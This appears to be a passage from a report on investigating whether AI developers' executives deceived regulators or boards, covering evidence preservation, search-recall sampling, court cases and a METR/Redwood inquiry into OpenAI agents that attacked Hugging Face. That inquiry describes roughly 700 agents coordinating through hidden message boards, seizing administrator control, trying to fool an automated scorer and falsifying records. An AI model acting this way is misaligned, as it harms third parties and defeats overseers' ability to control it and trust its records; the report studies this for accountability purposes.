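Congress has long maintained that it does not have to accept claims of attorney-client privilege, though its committees often do. The Supreme Court has suggested that witnesses keep the privilege when they appear before Congress. In EU competition cases, the courts do not protect advice from a company's in-house lawyers. If they took the same approach under the AI Act, the Commission might be able to obtain a message from OpenAI's general counsel that the FTC could not.

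Most US federal courts hold that if a company voluntarily shows a privileged report to a regulator, it can no longer withhold the report from private plaintiffs. Even an honest company may therefore refuse a regulator's request for fear of a lawsuit.

### Legal power and technical skill

The bodies that can compel evidence mostly employ lawyers and investigators, while the people who understand an AI developer's testing systems mostly work for developers or for outside groups with no legal powers. A lawyer investigating Hawley's allegation about the restarted tests might ask for "all documents concerning the incident," receive a summary, and never learn that the repository manager kept an access log. An engineer would know to ask for the log but could not make OpenAI produce it.

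Regulators can hire engineers, but AI developers pay more. Many people with the right experience have worked for the companies under investigation, own shares in them or depend on them for access to models. An agency that rules out everyone with such ties may have few experts left.

The EU comes closest to combining legal power and technical skill, since the Commission can compel access and appoint independent experts to use it. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* deals with the qualifications and independence of outside experts. It came from a workshop the Commission held while it was still deciding what to require of them. In the Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office also asked experts for advice on evaluating the most capable models.

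Even a perfect evaluation of a model would leave much of an allegation about executives untested. For example, it could show that the model can escape a test environment, but not whether anyone warned an executive about this. To find that out, the Commission would need messages and perhaps sworn testimony. Articles 91 and 92 do not let it compel such testimony.

An agency can reduce the gap by having technical experts help write its demands, as the Scientific Panel did for the requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. On Hawley's allegation, the experts could ask for specific records that OpenAI could not plausibly replace with blog posts: the repository manager's access logs from 26 June, the ticket for rebuilding the server, and the messages approving the restart.

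## Searching documents and messages

Even a precise demand for records is useless if they no longer exist. Many companies automatically delete workplace chats after days or weeks and wipe laptops when staff leave, so investigators try to stop deletion before they decide exactly what to read.

### Preserving and copying the evidence

A preservation notice is a demand that a company keep anything that might be relevant to an allegation. The company's lawyers should then send everyone likely to have such material a legal hold, which is an instruction not to delete it. In a US lawsuit, the duty to preserve begins as soon as a party can reasonably expect litigation, which may be before any notice arrives.

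A good notice names people, dates and systems. For Senator Hawley's allegation about the tests that OpenAI restarted in July 2026, the notice would cover chats, shared documents, calendars, incident tickets and meeting recordings from at least May to August. Investigators would also ask the company to switch off automatic deletion centrally and to confirm when it did so. If each employee has to change a setting, some will forget, and investigators may be unable to tell them from those who deliberately left deletion on.

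Companies can lose years of messages when they issue holds late. In a lawsuit over Google's advertising business, Texas and other states told the court that 61 of 202 custodians (the people whose files the lawyers were collecting) had received no hold until 2022. Texas had sent its first demand for evidence in September 2019. The states' claims appear in Edelman's digest of court filings, *Google Android Tying Confirmed Unlawful*. Edelman is a long-standing critic of Google.

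A notice also warns the people under suspicion, who may then delete evidence. A special committee can reduce that risk by having the company's IT staff copy the most important accounts the night before it sends the notice. An outsider without a search warrant usually has to accept the risk.

Investigators choose custodians by asking who would hold a record if the allegation were true, and who would hold one if it were false. In the dispute over what Altman told Murati about GPT-4 Turbo, the obvious custodians are Altman, Murati and Jason Kwon. The list should also include every lawyer who advised on the release, whoever kept the deployment safety board's records, the assistants who managed the executives' calendars, and former employees, whose accounts are often the first to be deleted.

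Specialists then copy whole devices and accounts, so that employees don't choose which emails investigators see. For each copy, software computes a hash, a short code derived from the entire contents. If someone later changes even a comma, recomputing the hash will produce a different code.

An email from 2023 may contain a link to a shared online safety report instead of an attachment, and the link opens the report as it stands today. To learn what the recipient could have read in 2023, an investigator has to obtain the version that existed when the email arrived.

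### Metadata and the timeline

Metadata is information about a file or message, such as who created it, when someone last changed it and who received it. It is often the best evidence of when an executive could have learned something, but it is easy to misread. Copying a file can give it a new creation date, and the person listed as the author of a slide deck may only have made the template.

Time zones cause some of the worst mistakes. A message sent from San Francisco at 6.30pm on 3 July appears as 1.30am on 4 July in a system that records Coordinated Universal Time. Suppose the message is a warning, and a calendar that uses local time shows that an executive approved a test at 8pm on 3 July. An investigator who overlooked the difference in time zones would conclude that the warning came after the approval.

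Once the times agree, the investigator can arrange the evidence in a timeline. Each entry should give its source, note who could have known about the event, and distinguish receiving a document from reading it. For example, an email in an executive's inbox at 9.04 proves only delivery, but a reply at 9.20 proves that the executive read at least part of it, though perhaps not the failed test result on page 31 of the attachment.

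A timeline can also clear someone of an allegation. If the message describing a failed safety test reached the chief executive two hours after the board meeting, it cannot show that he lied to the directors at the meeting. It might still show that he failed to correct what he had told them.

### Records that can expose deception

Deception leaves a difference between what someone knew and what they told others, so the most useful records usually come in pairs, such as a draft and its final version. A draft safety report might say that testers had not finished, while the published report omits this. The testers may have finished in the meantime, so the investigator needs to know who removed the sentence and what that person knew about the tests. An edit history can show who removed it and sometimes what they knew, since people often explain a deletion in a comment beside it.

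Investigators can compare board papers with the staff briefings behind them. A slide that reads "safety review complete" may be contradicted by a briefing from the previous day that lists two unfinished tests. But the discrepancy is evidence against an executive only if they received the briefing. Middle managers may have removed the bad news before it reached the executive, who would then have passed on a false statement in good faith.

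Calendar entries show that someone planned a meeting and whom they invited, but the invitees may not have attended or may have discussed something else. The entries are most useful for deciding whom to question and which hour of messages to examine.

Messages sent just after a meeting can be better evidence than its minutes, which someone may have tidied up. People who hear something odd often write to a colleague right away to ask about it. Kwon's reported reply that he was "confused where sam got that impression" is an example. He was reacting to a practical problem at work and was not anticipating a lawsuit, so he had less reason to slant his account. Such a message is still only one listener's impression, and the listener may have misheard.

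### Searching and reviewing

A large investigation collects far more documents and messages than anyone can read. Lawyers traditionally narrowed them down with keyword searches, which require guessing the words people used. Uber's security staff kept their log of a 2016 data breach under the name "Preacher Central Tracker", so a search for "data breach" could miss a message that used only the code name.

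Lawyers also tend to overestimate how well their keywords work. David Blair and M. E. Maron tested this in 1985 on about 40,000 documents from a lawsuit over a train accident. The lawyers thought they had found at least 75% of the relevant documents but had found about 20%. Employees on one side had avoided the word "accident" and written about an "event" or a "situation".

With later software, reviewers mark some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and the program ranks the rest by how closely they resemble the relevant ones. Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack compared this method with manual review in 2011, using results from a public research exercise. On average, the software-assisted teams found about 77% of the relevant documents, and about 85% of the documents they selected were relevant. The manual reviewers found about 59% of the relevant documents, and about 32% of their selections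 were relevant.

Investigators can now describe what they want in writing and have a language model read every message for it. This suits allegations of deception, because the most revealing message may contain none of the expected words. *Exploration of Open Large Language Models for eDiscovery* (Pai et al., 2023) compared commercial models with open ones, which anyone can download and run. The commercial models judged relevance better from instructions alone, but open models trained on a particular topic often outperformed them.

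The models Pai and his colleagues tested are now several generations old, so the results probably understate what current models can do. The finding about open models is still useful for investigating an AI developer, because an agency examining OpenAI could run an open model on its own computers instead of sending OpenAI's confidential messages to OpenAI's own model or a competitor's.

A language model can still misjudge a message whose meaning depends on context outside it. "Let's keep the deck simple" may be sensible advice about slides or an instruction to leave out a failed test. Investigators should read the original messages around anything a model flags, and never quote a model's summary as evidence.

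### Testing what a search missed

Recall is the share of all relevant documents that a search found. An investigator can't know it exactly without reading every document, but can estimate it by reading a random sample of those the search rejected.

Suppose a company has 1,000,000 messages. A search flags 30,000 of them, and reviewers find that 6,000 are relevant. The investigator then reads a random sample of 1,500 from the 970,000 unread messages and finds 3 relevant ones, or 0.2%. That rate implies that the search missed about 1,940 relevant messages. The search therefore found 6,000 of roughly 7,940 relevant messages, a recall of about 76%.

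That estimate is rough because it depends on only three messages. The 95% confidence interval for the number missed runs from about 400 to 5,700, so recall could be anywhere from about 51% to 94%. A company that reported "76% recall" without this range would make the estimate seem more precise than it is.

Even if the sample contained no relevant messages, the search could still have missed some. If a share p of the unread messages is relevant, the chance that a sample of n messages contains no relevant ones is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. With no relevant messages in a sample of 1,500, up to about 0.2% of the unread messages could still be relevant, at 95% confidence. That is again about 1,940 messages, so the sample would only support a claim that recall was at least 76%. To support a claim of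 at least 95%, the investigator would need a sample of about 9,200 messages with no relevant ones.

The estimate from a sample also depends on how accurately reviewers read it. If they overlook one relevant message in three, the search missed about 50% more relevant messages than they estimate. Reviewers should not know which messages the search rejected, since someone who expects to find nothing will read less carefully. Investigators can conceal this by mixing the sample with messages the search flagged.

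A search that finds 95% of relevant messages can return thousands of routine emails about a release and still miss the chief executive's single admission that nobody had tested the model. A sample of 1,500 messages out of 970,000 would have about a 0.15% chance of including that message. For the few days around an alleged lie, it is safer to read everything the main participants sent one another, whether or not a search flagged it.

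The test also covers only collected messages. If an executive discussed the matter on a personal phone that nobody copied, investigators could achieve 100% recall on the company's messages and still miss the most important conversation.

Follow-up requests are meant to find gaps in the records already produced. An investigator can count each custodian's messages by day and ask why someone who normally sends 40 a day sent none during the week of a release. A message that ends "see attached" should have an attachment. If someone writes "moving this to Signal", the investigator should request the Signal chat.

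### Deleted messages and what courts infer

A message missing from one phone may still be on the other person's phone, on a linked laptop, or in an earlier backup. Executives often object to handing over personal phones because the phones also contain family messages and medical information. An independent examiner can copy the phone and give investigators only the messages between named people on agreed dates.

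If nothing survives, a court may assume that the lost evidence would have hurt the party that lost it, which is called an adverse inference. US federal courts can do this for electronic messages only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of them. If the party was only careless, the court can take milder measures, such as letting the opponent present evidence about the loss.

The best-known recent rulings concern Google's internal chats. In 2008, according to Edelman, the company's top lawyer, Kent Walker, warned staff to think twice before writing about "hot topics" and announced that Google would keep fewer instant messages. One-to-one chats disappeared after 24 hours unless an employee switched on the history setting, and Google left that choice to employees even when they were under a legal hold. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, testified that he knew chats would disappear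 even if a legal hold required Google to keep them.

Judges agreed that Google had failed to keep evidence but responded differently:

- In a suit by Epic Games, the maker of *Fortnite*, Judge James Donato found that the failure was intentional. He told the jurors that they could infer that the missing chats were unfavourable to Google, but did not require them to. The jury found against Google, and McKeown (2025), in *Epic Games, Inc. v. Google LLC*, upheld the verdict for a federal appeals court.
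- Judge Amit Mehta ruled in 2024 that Google had an illegal monopoly in internet search, but declined to punish it for the lost chats. He wrote that Google had trained its employees "rather effectively, not to create 'bad' evidence", according to the ABA Journal, and warned that it might not be so lucky in the next case.
- Judge Leonie Brinkema found against Google over advertising technology in April 2025. She too imposed no sanctions, but added that her decision did not condone the failure to keep chats, as reported in IPWatchdog's *In Latest Antitrust Blow for Google, Judge Finds Search Giant Monopolizes Certain* (2025).

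Legal Dive reported that Google has said the deleted messages were not substantive. Its opponents cannot disprove this without the messages. An expert for Texas and the other states estimated that 87% of the chats in one set of logs were lost, but that figure doesn't show how important the lost chats were. Plaintiffs in another case argued that Mehta and Brinkema declined to draw an adverse inference only because they had already found Google liable without one. If so, the deletions could have decided a closer case.

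Delaware's courts are stricter than the federal courts because they can draw an adverse inference if a party was reckless, even without proof that it meant to hide anything. In May 2026 Vice Chancellor Travis Laster imposed sanctions in a case about the merger of World Wrestling Entertainment. He found that the company's controlling shareholder and senior officers had destroyed Signal messages, at least recklessly, after receiving legal holds, according to *Court of Chancery Imposes Sanctions for Spoliation of Signal Messages* by Tosch Hoggatt, Goudiss and Hoschander.

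Outside court, an investigator should infer less from a deletion the more likely it would have been if the executive were honest. If a company deletes everyone's chats after 24 hours, an honest executive's chats will be missing too, so their absence is no evidence against that person, though the policy may be evidence about whoever set it. Turning on disappearing messages the day after a preservation notice is much stronger evidence against an executive, because an honest one would be less likely to do it.

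Even a judge who draws a strong inference from the loss of a message may assume only that it would have hurt the company's case, not that it contained a particular confession.

### The conviction of Joseph Sullivan

The prosecution of Joseph Sullivan, Uber's former chief security officer, shows how documents can prove that an executive knowingly obstructed a regulator. The FTC was investigating Uber's data security after a 2014 breach and had demanded information about any other breaches. Sullivan supervised some of Uber's answers and testified. The account below is based on the Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges* and the appeal opinion in *USA v. Sullivan* (McKeown, 2025).

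| Date | Event | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|
| 4 November 2016 | Sullivan testified to the FTC about Uber's data security | He knew about the investigation and its subject |
| 14 November 2016 | Hackers emailed him that they had stolen Uber's data | He learned of a breach like the one the FTC was investigating |
| December 2016 | Uber paid the hackers $100,000, and they signed an agreement stating that they had taken no data | The statement was false, and Sullivan's team had already verified the theft |
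| Autumn 2017 | Sullivan deleted details of the stolen data from a draft summary for Uber's new chief executive | He was still hiding the scale of the breach a year later |
| November 2017 | Uber's new management told the FTC and the public | The FTC withdrew its acceptance of the settlement and negotiated a new one |

To convict Sullivan of obstruction, the jury had to find that an agency proceeding was under way, that he knew about it, and that he intentionally and corruptly tried to obstruct it. His own testimony made his knowledge of the investigation hard to dispute. While the team was still deciding what to do, its log linked the new breach to the investigation, with comments that he "was just deposed on this specific topic" and that the breach could "play very badly" given what Uber had told the FTC.

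The agreement with the hackers was the clearest evidence of purpose. Uber classed the payment as a bug bounty, a reward for outsiders who report security flaws, although it usually capped bounties at $10,000. Trial exhibits included edits to the agreement attributed to Sullivan. Craig Clark, an Uber lawyer who reported to him, testified that Sullivan came up with the sentence saying the hackers had taken no data. Clark said he told Sullivan the sentence was wrong, and Sullivan replied that it would stay. This testimony strengthened the edit history as evidence because it indicated that Sullivan knew the sentence was false when he kept it.

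Sullivan's lawyers argued that there was no cover-up because he had told many colleagues. They said Uber's legal department and other managers knew about the breach, the Star-Advertiser (2022) reported. This was partly true, since he had told the chief executive at the time, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. But by McKeown's account he never told Uber's general counsel, though he assured other employees that he had. Telling colleagues also did not inform the FTC. After the breach had exposed unencrypted data, Sullivan approved new statements to the agency that Uber encrypted its stored data.

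The jury also convicted Sullivan of misprision, the crime of knowing about a federal felony and concealing it. He said he thought the agreement had made the hackers' access lawful after the fact. McKeown replied that an agreement honestly meant to do that would have described the incident accurately. A year later, Sullivan was still calling the hackers "unauthorized" in an email to the new chief executive. He had prosecuted computer crime earlier in his career, so the jury could infer that he knew hacking was a felony.

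On appeal, Sullivan argued that he could not be guilty of withholding information that he personally had no duty to disclose. The court did not decide that point. It held that Uber clearly had a duty to disclose, and that the jury must have found that Sullivan caused Uber to break it. An executive whose company is answering a regulator may therefore be guilty of obstruction even if someone else signs the answers.

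Sullivan received three years' probation. The trial judge warned that the next defendant in a similar case would go to prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal in June 2026 (*Order List*, 2026).

### The acquittal of Mark Forkner

Mark Forkner wrote a message that looked more like a confession than anything in Sullivan's case. He was chief technical pilot for Boeing's 737 MAX and advised the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on what pilots needed to learn about the aircraft. In November 2016 he told a colleague in a chat, "So I basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)." Two MAX aircraft later crashed, partly because of flight-control software called MCAS. Prosecutors charged Forkner with fraud for allegedly hiding that Boeing had expanded MCAS to operate at low speeds. A jury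 acquitted him in March 2022 after deliberating for less than two hours.

Forkner's message ended with the word "unknowingly", which made it difficult for prosecutors to use. If he had misled the FAA unknowingly, his earlier statements were errors. The message could help prove deception only if it showed that he had since learned of the change, and if he then kept it from the FAA. He wrote it after a simulator behaved strangely at low speed. AviationPros' *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution* reports that the only defence witness, a Boeing test pilot, testified that the simulator had malfunctioned. Forkner had reported the fault, and the test pilot had it fixed. On that account, Forkner had seen a glitch, not the new version of MCAS.

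Prosecutors also had testimony from David Loffing, a senior Boeing engineer, who said that Forkner had called him some time after the simulator session to ask whether MCAS now worked at low speed, and that he had confirmed it. Forkner's FAA counterpart, Stacey Klein, testified that Forkner never told her and that "he lied". If Loffing remembered the call correctly, Forkner knew about the change, which the chat alone could not prove. But neither side produced an email, text or note about the call, and Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's group a document that described the old version of MCAS. The written record was therefore consistent with Forkner's claim that he learned of the change only after the first crash.

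Forkner's lawyers also disputed whether the omission mattered. One of them, Gerger, writes in *Lessons from the Boeing 737 MAX Criminal Trial* (2022) that the defence found evidence that other Boeing employees had told other FAA staff about the low-speed version. Klein herself had been invited to meetings about it. This is one side's account, and an invitation does not prove that she attended. But if the FAA already had the information, prosecutors would find it harder to show that Forkner's silence deceived the agency.

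The acquittal does not show that Loffing's account was false or that Boeing was candid with the FAA. The Justice Department had accused the company itself of deceiving regulators, but a judge dismissed that case in November 2025 at the department's request. According to Fortune (2025), he wrote that the deal behind the dismissal "fails to secure the necessary accountability".

A written record of the call with Loffing might have changed Forkner's trial. Prosecutors in Sullivan's case could compare his edits and the false agreement with what he had told the FTC days earlier, so they did not depend on one message. In an AI case, a chief executive's message that "I basically lied to the board" would prove little until an investigator had found the statement it referred to and established what the executive knew at the time.

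Prosecutors in Forkner's case gave the defence 15.4 million documents, marked 19,000 of them (about 0.12%) as especially important, and said they had found nothing favourable to Forkner. Gerger argues that prosecutors often fail to recognise what would help a defendant, though he does not accuse these prosecutors of bad faith. His team found its evidence about the FAA by searching the whole collection. Before accusing anyone, an investigator can run a second search for messages that support the innocent explanation and test that search's recall with a separate sample.

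## Checking claims against technical records

Neither side at Forkner's trial produced a record of the most important phone call, but much of the work at an AI developer is recorded automatically. Starting a test, saving a new version of a model or opening a page of results usually creates a log entry with a time and an account name. An investigator can use these entries to check whether and when something happened, but they seldom show what an executive believed about it.

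### What a developer's systems record

| Record | What it usually contains | A claim it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation log | The test, model version, settings, time and score | "We tested this model before release" | Whether anyone acted on the score |
| Release approval | Who approved a model, when and on what conditions | "The safety board approved it" | What the approvers knew |
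| Model registry | Every saved version of a model and its origin | "We released the version we tested" | Whether the differences matter |
| Computing ledger | The chips and hours each project used | "We gave the safety team a fifth of our computing" | Whether the team needed more |
| Access log | Which account opened or changed a file | "Nobody had seen the results" | Who was using the account |
| Incident ticket | The alert, the responders, their decisions and whom they notified | "Management did not know" | Conversations outside the ticket |

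Suppose a chief executive told the board that a model had passed its tests for dangerous capabilities before release. An investigator can start with the model that customers received and find its identifier in the registry. If the claim is true, the evaluation logs should contain a completed test of a version with that identifier, and the release approval should be dated after the test.

Developers often keep adjusting a model until shortly before release, so the identifiers may not match. If engineers trained the model for another two weeks after the test, "we tested this model" is strictly false. The chief executive could still have said it honestly if the safety staff thought the changes were too small to matter. In that case, there should be a message or ticket in which they said so.

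The investigator also needs the records of every run of the test, including any that staff stopped early, because the same model can pass one run and fail another. A slide showing only a pass would be accurate but badly misleading if the model usually fails. If a model has a 30% chance of passing each time and staff run the test ten times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

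Technical records also have weaknesses. Some systems delete logs after a month or two, so a preservation notice should name those systems. Several people may share one account, in which case the log may not show who acted. Administrators can often alter logs, so records held outside the company, such as a cloud provider's invoices or an outside evaluator's notes, are valuable. If an employee filters the data before handing it over, the investigator can't see what was removed. It is safer to watch an engineer run the search and to keep the exact search terms, so that another expert can work out what the search missed.

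### The promise of 20% of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people. It said it was dedicating "20% of the compute we've secured to date" to the problem over the next four years. Compute is computing power, mostly time on the specialised chips that train and run AI models.

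When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman replied that "he's right we have a lot more to do", but did not address the 20% figure. Later that month, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, Fortune, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, reported that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly refused its requests for chips.

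Whether OpenAI broke its promise depends on what the promise meant. "Secured to date" seems to mean only the computing that OpenAI had bought or reserved by July 2023. Suppose that came to 100 units, and that OpenAI then bought more and used 25 units in the first year, 50 in the second, 100 in the third and 200 in the fourth.

| What "20%" could mean | Owed over four years | Owed in the first year |
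|---|---|---|
| A fifth of what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, in equal yearly amounts | 20 units | 5 units |
| The same total, mostly in the final year | 20 units | Perhaps 1 unit |
| A fifth of everything OpenAI uses each year | 75 units | 5 units |

Under the equal-amounts reading, OpenAI would keep its promise by giving the team 5 units in the fourth year, only 2.5% of the company's computing that year. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the computing at the end, the team could have received almost nothing by May 2024 without OpenAI breaking its promise. Fortune's sources said it was unclear even inside the company how OpenAI would calculate the figure. The announcement also dedicated the computing to a problem, not exclusively to one team, so OpenAI might count related work elsewhere in the company.

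The most useful records would be those of the job scheduler, the software that assigns chips to programs. For each job, it typically records the project, the number and type of chips, and the start and end times. An investigator can add up the chip-hours for each project, but has to allow for the age of the chips. If new chips do three times as much work per hour as old ones, a team with 20% of the chip-hours, all on old chips, gets only about 8% of the computing when everyone else uses new ones.

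The scheduler's records do not include work the team wanted to do but couldn't. To identify that work, an investigator needs the limits on how many chips each team could use over time and the requests managers refused. Purchase contracts would show how much computing OpenAI had secured by July 2023. Microsoft, which then supplied nearly all of it, should have matching invoices, though these would not show how much each team used.

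Even a complete ledger could prove only that the team received less than it was promised. To show that the promise was deceptive, an investigator would need the computing budget from around the time of the announcement. If that budget gave the team 2%, with no plan to make up the difference, whoever approved both the announcement and the budget would have to explain the discrepancy.

None of these ledgers is public. The evidence that OpenAI fell short is Leike's statements and the accounts of unnamed people, and no court or regulator has ruled on the question. The four-year period runs until July 2027.

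### The METR and Redwood investigation

The best documented case of outsiders working with a developer's technical records is METR and Redwood's investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. Before starting, Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and were any of them in use inside the company or intended for release?
2. What instructions did the agents have?
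3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. What was their reasoning, and how did it change?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did separate agents collaborate significantly?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their behaviour?

The first six resemble questions that METR had already published as a model for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh. The agreement left out three other topics from METR's model: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how their training had produced the behaviour. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the security breach, and the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

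OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which was somewhat longer than Fortune reported. Nearly all the records the team reviewed, though, were from 7 July or later. The team therefore did not examine the agents' earlier use of improvised message boards, which began in May, or their takeover of parts of OpenAI's systems after 13 July.

None of the seven questions concerned what an executive knew, decided or said, so the investigation can neither support nor refute an allegation that OpenAI's leaders deceived anyone.

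Over six days at OpenAI, the team interviewed nine researchers in some depth and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts, each a record of one agent's actions and reasoning. The team could request data but could not search OpenAI's systems itself or run the internal research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had blocked access to that model and said its own researchers could not use it either. METR took no payment, but it accepted roughly $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models for the analysis.

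OpenAI agreed at the start that the team could publish the general scope and terms of its work, but the company could redact anything else that was not already public. The team's private report quoted more than 100 extracts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, so the team paraphrased some of the others.

OpenAI also formally attested that the transcripts were unredacted. The investigators noticed no sign that this was false, but they could not compare the transcripts with the originals. An investigator with a subpoena could make that comparison later, and a false attestation would then be strong evidence of obstruction if whoever gave it knew that material was missing.

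METR had accepted tighter terms before. In 2025 it reviewed OpenAI's tests of whether someone could retrain gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, for dangerous uses. METR (2025) disclosed that its nondisclosure agreement required it to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval.

### How the findings changed between visits

The investigators originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. The company invited them back twice, and the findings changed substantially each time.

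| Visit | Records available | Effect on the findings |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80 transcripts, then about 200 more; the full message board, late on the last day | The team could not draw confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same main records, with explanations of how OpenAI had selected them | The team understood the agents' reasoning better, and found that most of the attack was missing from its transcripts |
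| 15–16 August | About 1,200 transcripts, some of which the team already had | The team could reconstruct the agents' main projects and who had organised them |

On the first visit, the team worked mainly from transcripts that OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of a break-in. Such a search could easily miss agents that planned or coordinated the work without attacking anything themselves. On 3 August the team proposed a much broader collection, but offered to continue with what it had if it could say in its report what was missing. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that the broader collection would take substantially longer to assemble.

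On its second visit, the team measured how much activity was missing from the records and included the result in its draft. OpenAI repeated the measurement, agreed that most of the activity was missing, and collected a fuller set of records. An investigator without legal powers can't force a company to produce more records, but can publish an estimate of how much is missing. The prospect of publication may have encouraged OpenAI to produce the additional records.

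With the fuller set, the team corrected some mistakes. It had assumed that a word appearing throughout the messages referred to a phase of a project, but the word was the name of an agent that had assigned much of the work. The team also learned that the agents had falsified some of the records, though it found only small and obvious cases.

The team found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to work separately had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. The findings also changed the public understanding of why they did so. Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought* acknowledges that its earlier coverage had wrongly described the attack as an attempt to steal test answers. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, and most of them were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they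 could fool it.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on the same day as the team's report, still described agents' online searches for solutions as a primary driver of the incident, though it too said that many agents already had the answers. The team's figures show how both accounts could be partly right. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in finding solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records for about 30%. But an AI model produced these classifications, and the investigators did not have time to check them in detail.

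### Testing whether the records were complete

The investigation's most useful method for other inquiries was its test for missing records. Each message should have appeared both on the message board and in the transcript of the agent that wrote it, so the team could pick a message from the board at random and search the transcripts for it. If nobody could find where an agent wrote it, that agent's transcript was probably missing or incomplete.

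On the second visit, the team drew 100 messages at random. Fifteen concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the team could trace only three to their authors. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. The company then sampled 2,000 messages, identified about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for matches the search missed, OpenAI estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

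The team repeated the test on the fuller set with 100 messages from 7 to 13 July:

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action that wrote the message | 93 |
| Found the likely agent, but not the exact action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

The team concluded that the agents in its collection produced well over 95% of the activity on the board, but that it had records of only a bit over 90%, because many transcripts had gaps. Both estimates are reasonable, though a sample of 100 messages leaves some uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval is about 94.6% to almost 100% for the 99 messages with a known or likely author, and about 86% to 97% for the 93 exact matches. Even if all 100 had matched exactly, up to about 3% of the board's messages could still have been missing from the records, by the rule of three.

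METR's test could reveal records that the company had not handed over, because messages from the missing agents were still on the board. Sampling the emails that a search rejected would not reveal such records.

The test covered only the main message board, and the agents sometimes communicated elsewhere. OpenAI estimated that this board held at least 95% of what the agents had exchanged through the same software system. The investigators thought this estimate was plausible but did not check it carefully. OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, a day after agents gained powers that might have let them delete messages. The investigators thought deletion was unlikely but could not rule it out.

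An investigator could use the same method to test an allegation about executives. They could draw 100 alerts at random from a company's monitoring software and look for the incident ticket that should have followed each one. If 30 tickets were missing, either staff never opened them or the company did not hand them over, and both possibilities would be worth asking about. The investigator could also draw models from the company's registry and look for their release approvals.

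Many transcripts were also millions of tokens long (tokens are the fragments of words that AI models process), so the team relied heavily on AI agents to read them. It mostly used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These assistants produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, some of it wrong. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another did not make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The team noticed no deliberate lies but was not confident it would have caught them. Having a model from a different developer also read the transcripts would reduce this risk.

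The transcripts also lacked exact times for individual actions, so the team estimated them from occasions when an agent happened to see a clock. The team tested this method by hiding known times and trying to predict them. The median error was about 12 seconds, but the largest was about nine hours. Most estimates were accurate enough for a chronology of the attack, but an investigator trying to show that an event came before an executive's decision would want the original server logs.

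### OpenAI's account of its own alerts

The technical report that OpenAI published alongside the METR and Redwood report is more relevant to allegations about people, because it covers what the company's staff noticed and did. But Wijk and colleagues did not see it before publication, and checking it was outside their scope.

| Date in 2026 | What staff or monitoring tools detected | What happened next |
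|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | According to OpenAI, leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected unusual network activity, which responders traced to agents using a message board during a test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
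| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of a software system | OpenAI took the system offline and kept a copy of its storage; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests, and the next day connected its agents to the Hugging Face attack |

OpenAI says that the existence of the message board and the significance of the agents' communications "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response" in early July. Yet its responders had identified the message board on 27 June. Both statements can be true if nobody told those leaders about the June finding. The incident tickets should show whom the responders notified and whether anyone opened the June ticket before the tests resumed.

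OpenAI's wording also covers only the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents, which leaves open what Altman and other senior executives knew. To test the reported claim that employees had warned executives about poor monitoring, an investigator would need the executives' messages as well as the tickets.

The technical report says that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's shorter account says that some "should have". Only "should have" concedes that someone made a mistake. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it had handled the warnings. An investigator could ask for the drafts of both documents and find out who chose each phrase.

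Investigators can check OpenAI's account of the attack against Hugging Face's records. On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face login details among files that the agents had stored on another service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these during its own response. It had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account while investigating. According to TechSpot, Hugging Face reconstructed around 17,600 of the attackers' actions. Neither company controlled the other's logs, so the match is good evidence that OpenAI's agents carried out the attack, but it doesn't show who at OpenAI knew about the earlier warnings.

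Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI's report was almost entirely text and left out the exact instructions staff had given the agents. Hugging Face had published lines of code and evidence from its systems. An outside expert can therefore check parts of Hugging Face's account but has to take more of OpenAI's on trust.

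### Access that depends on permission

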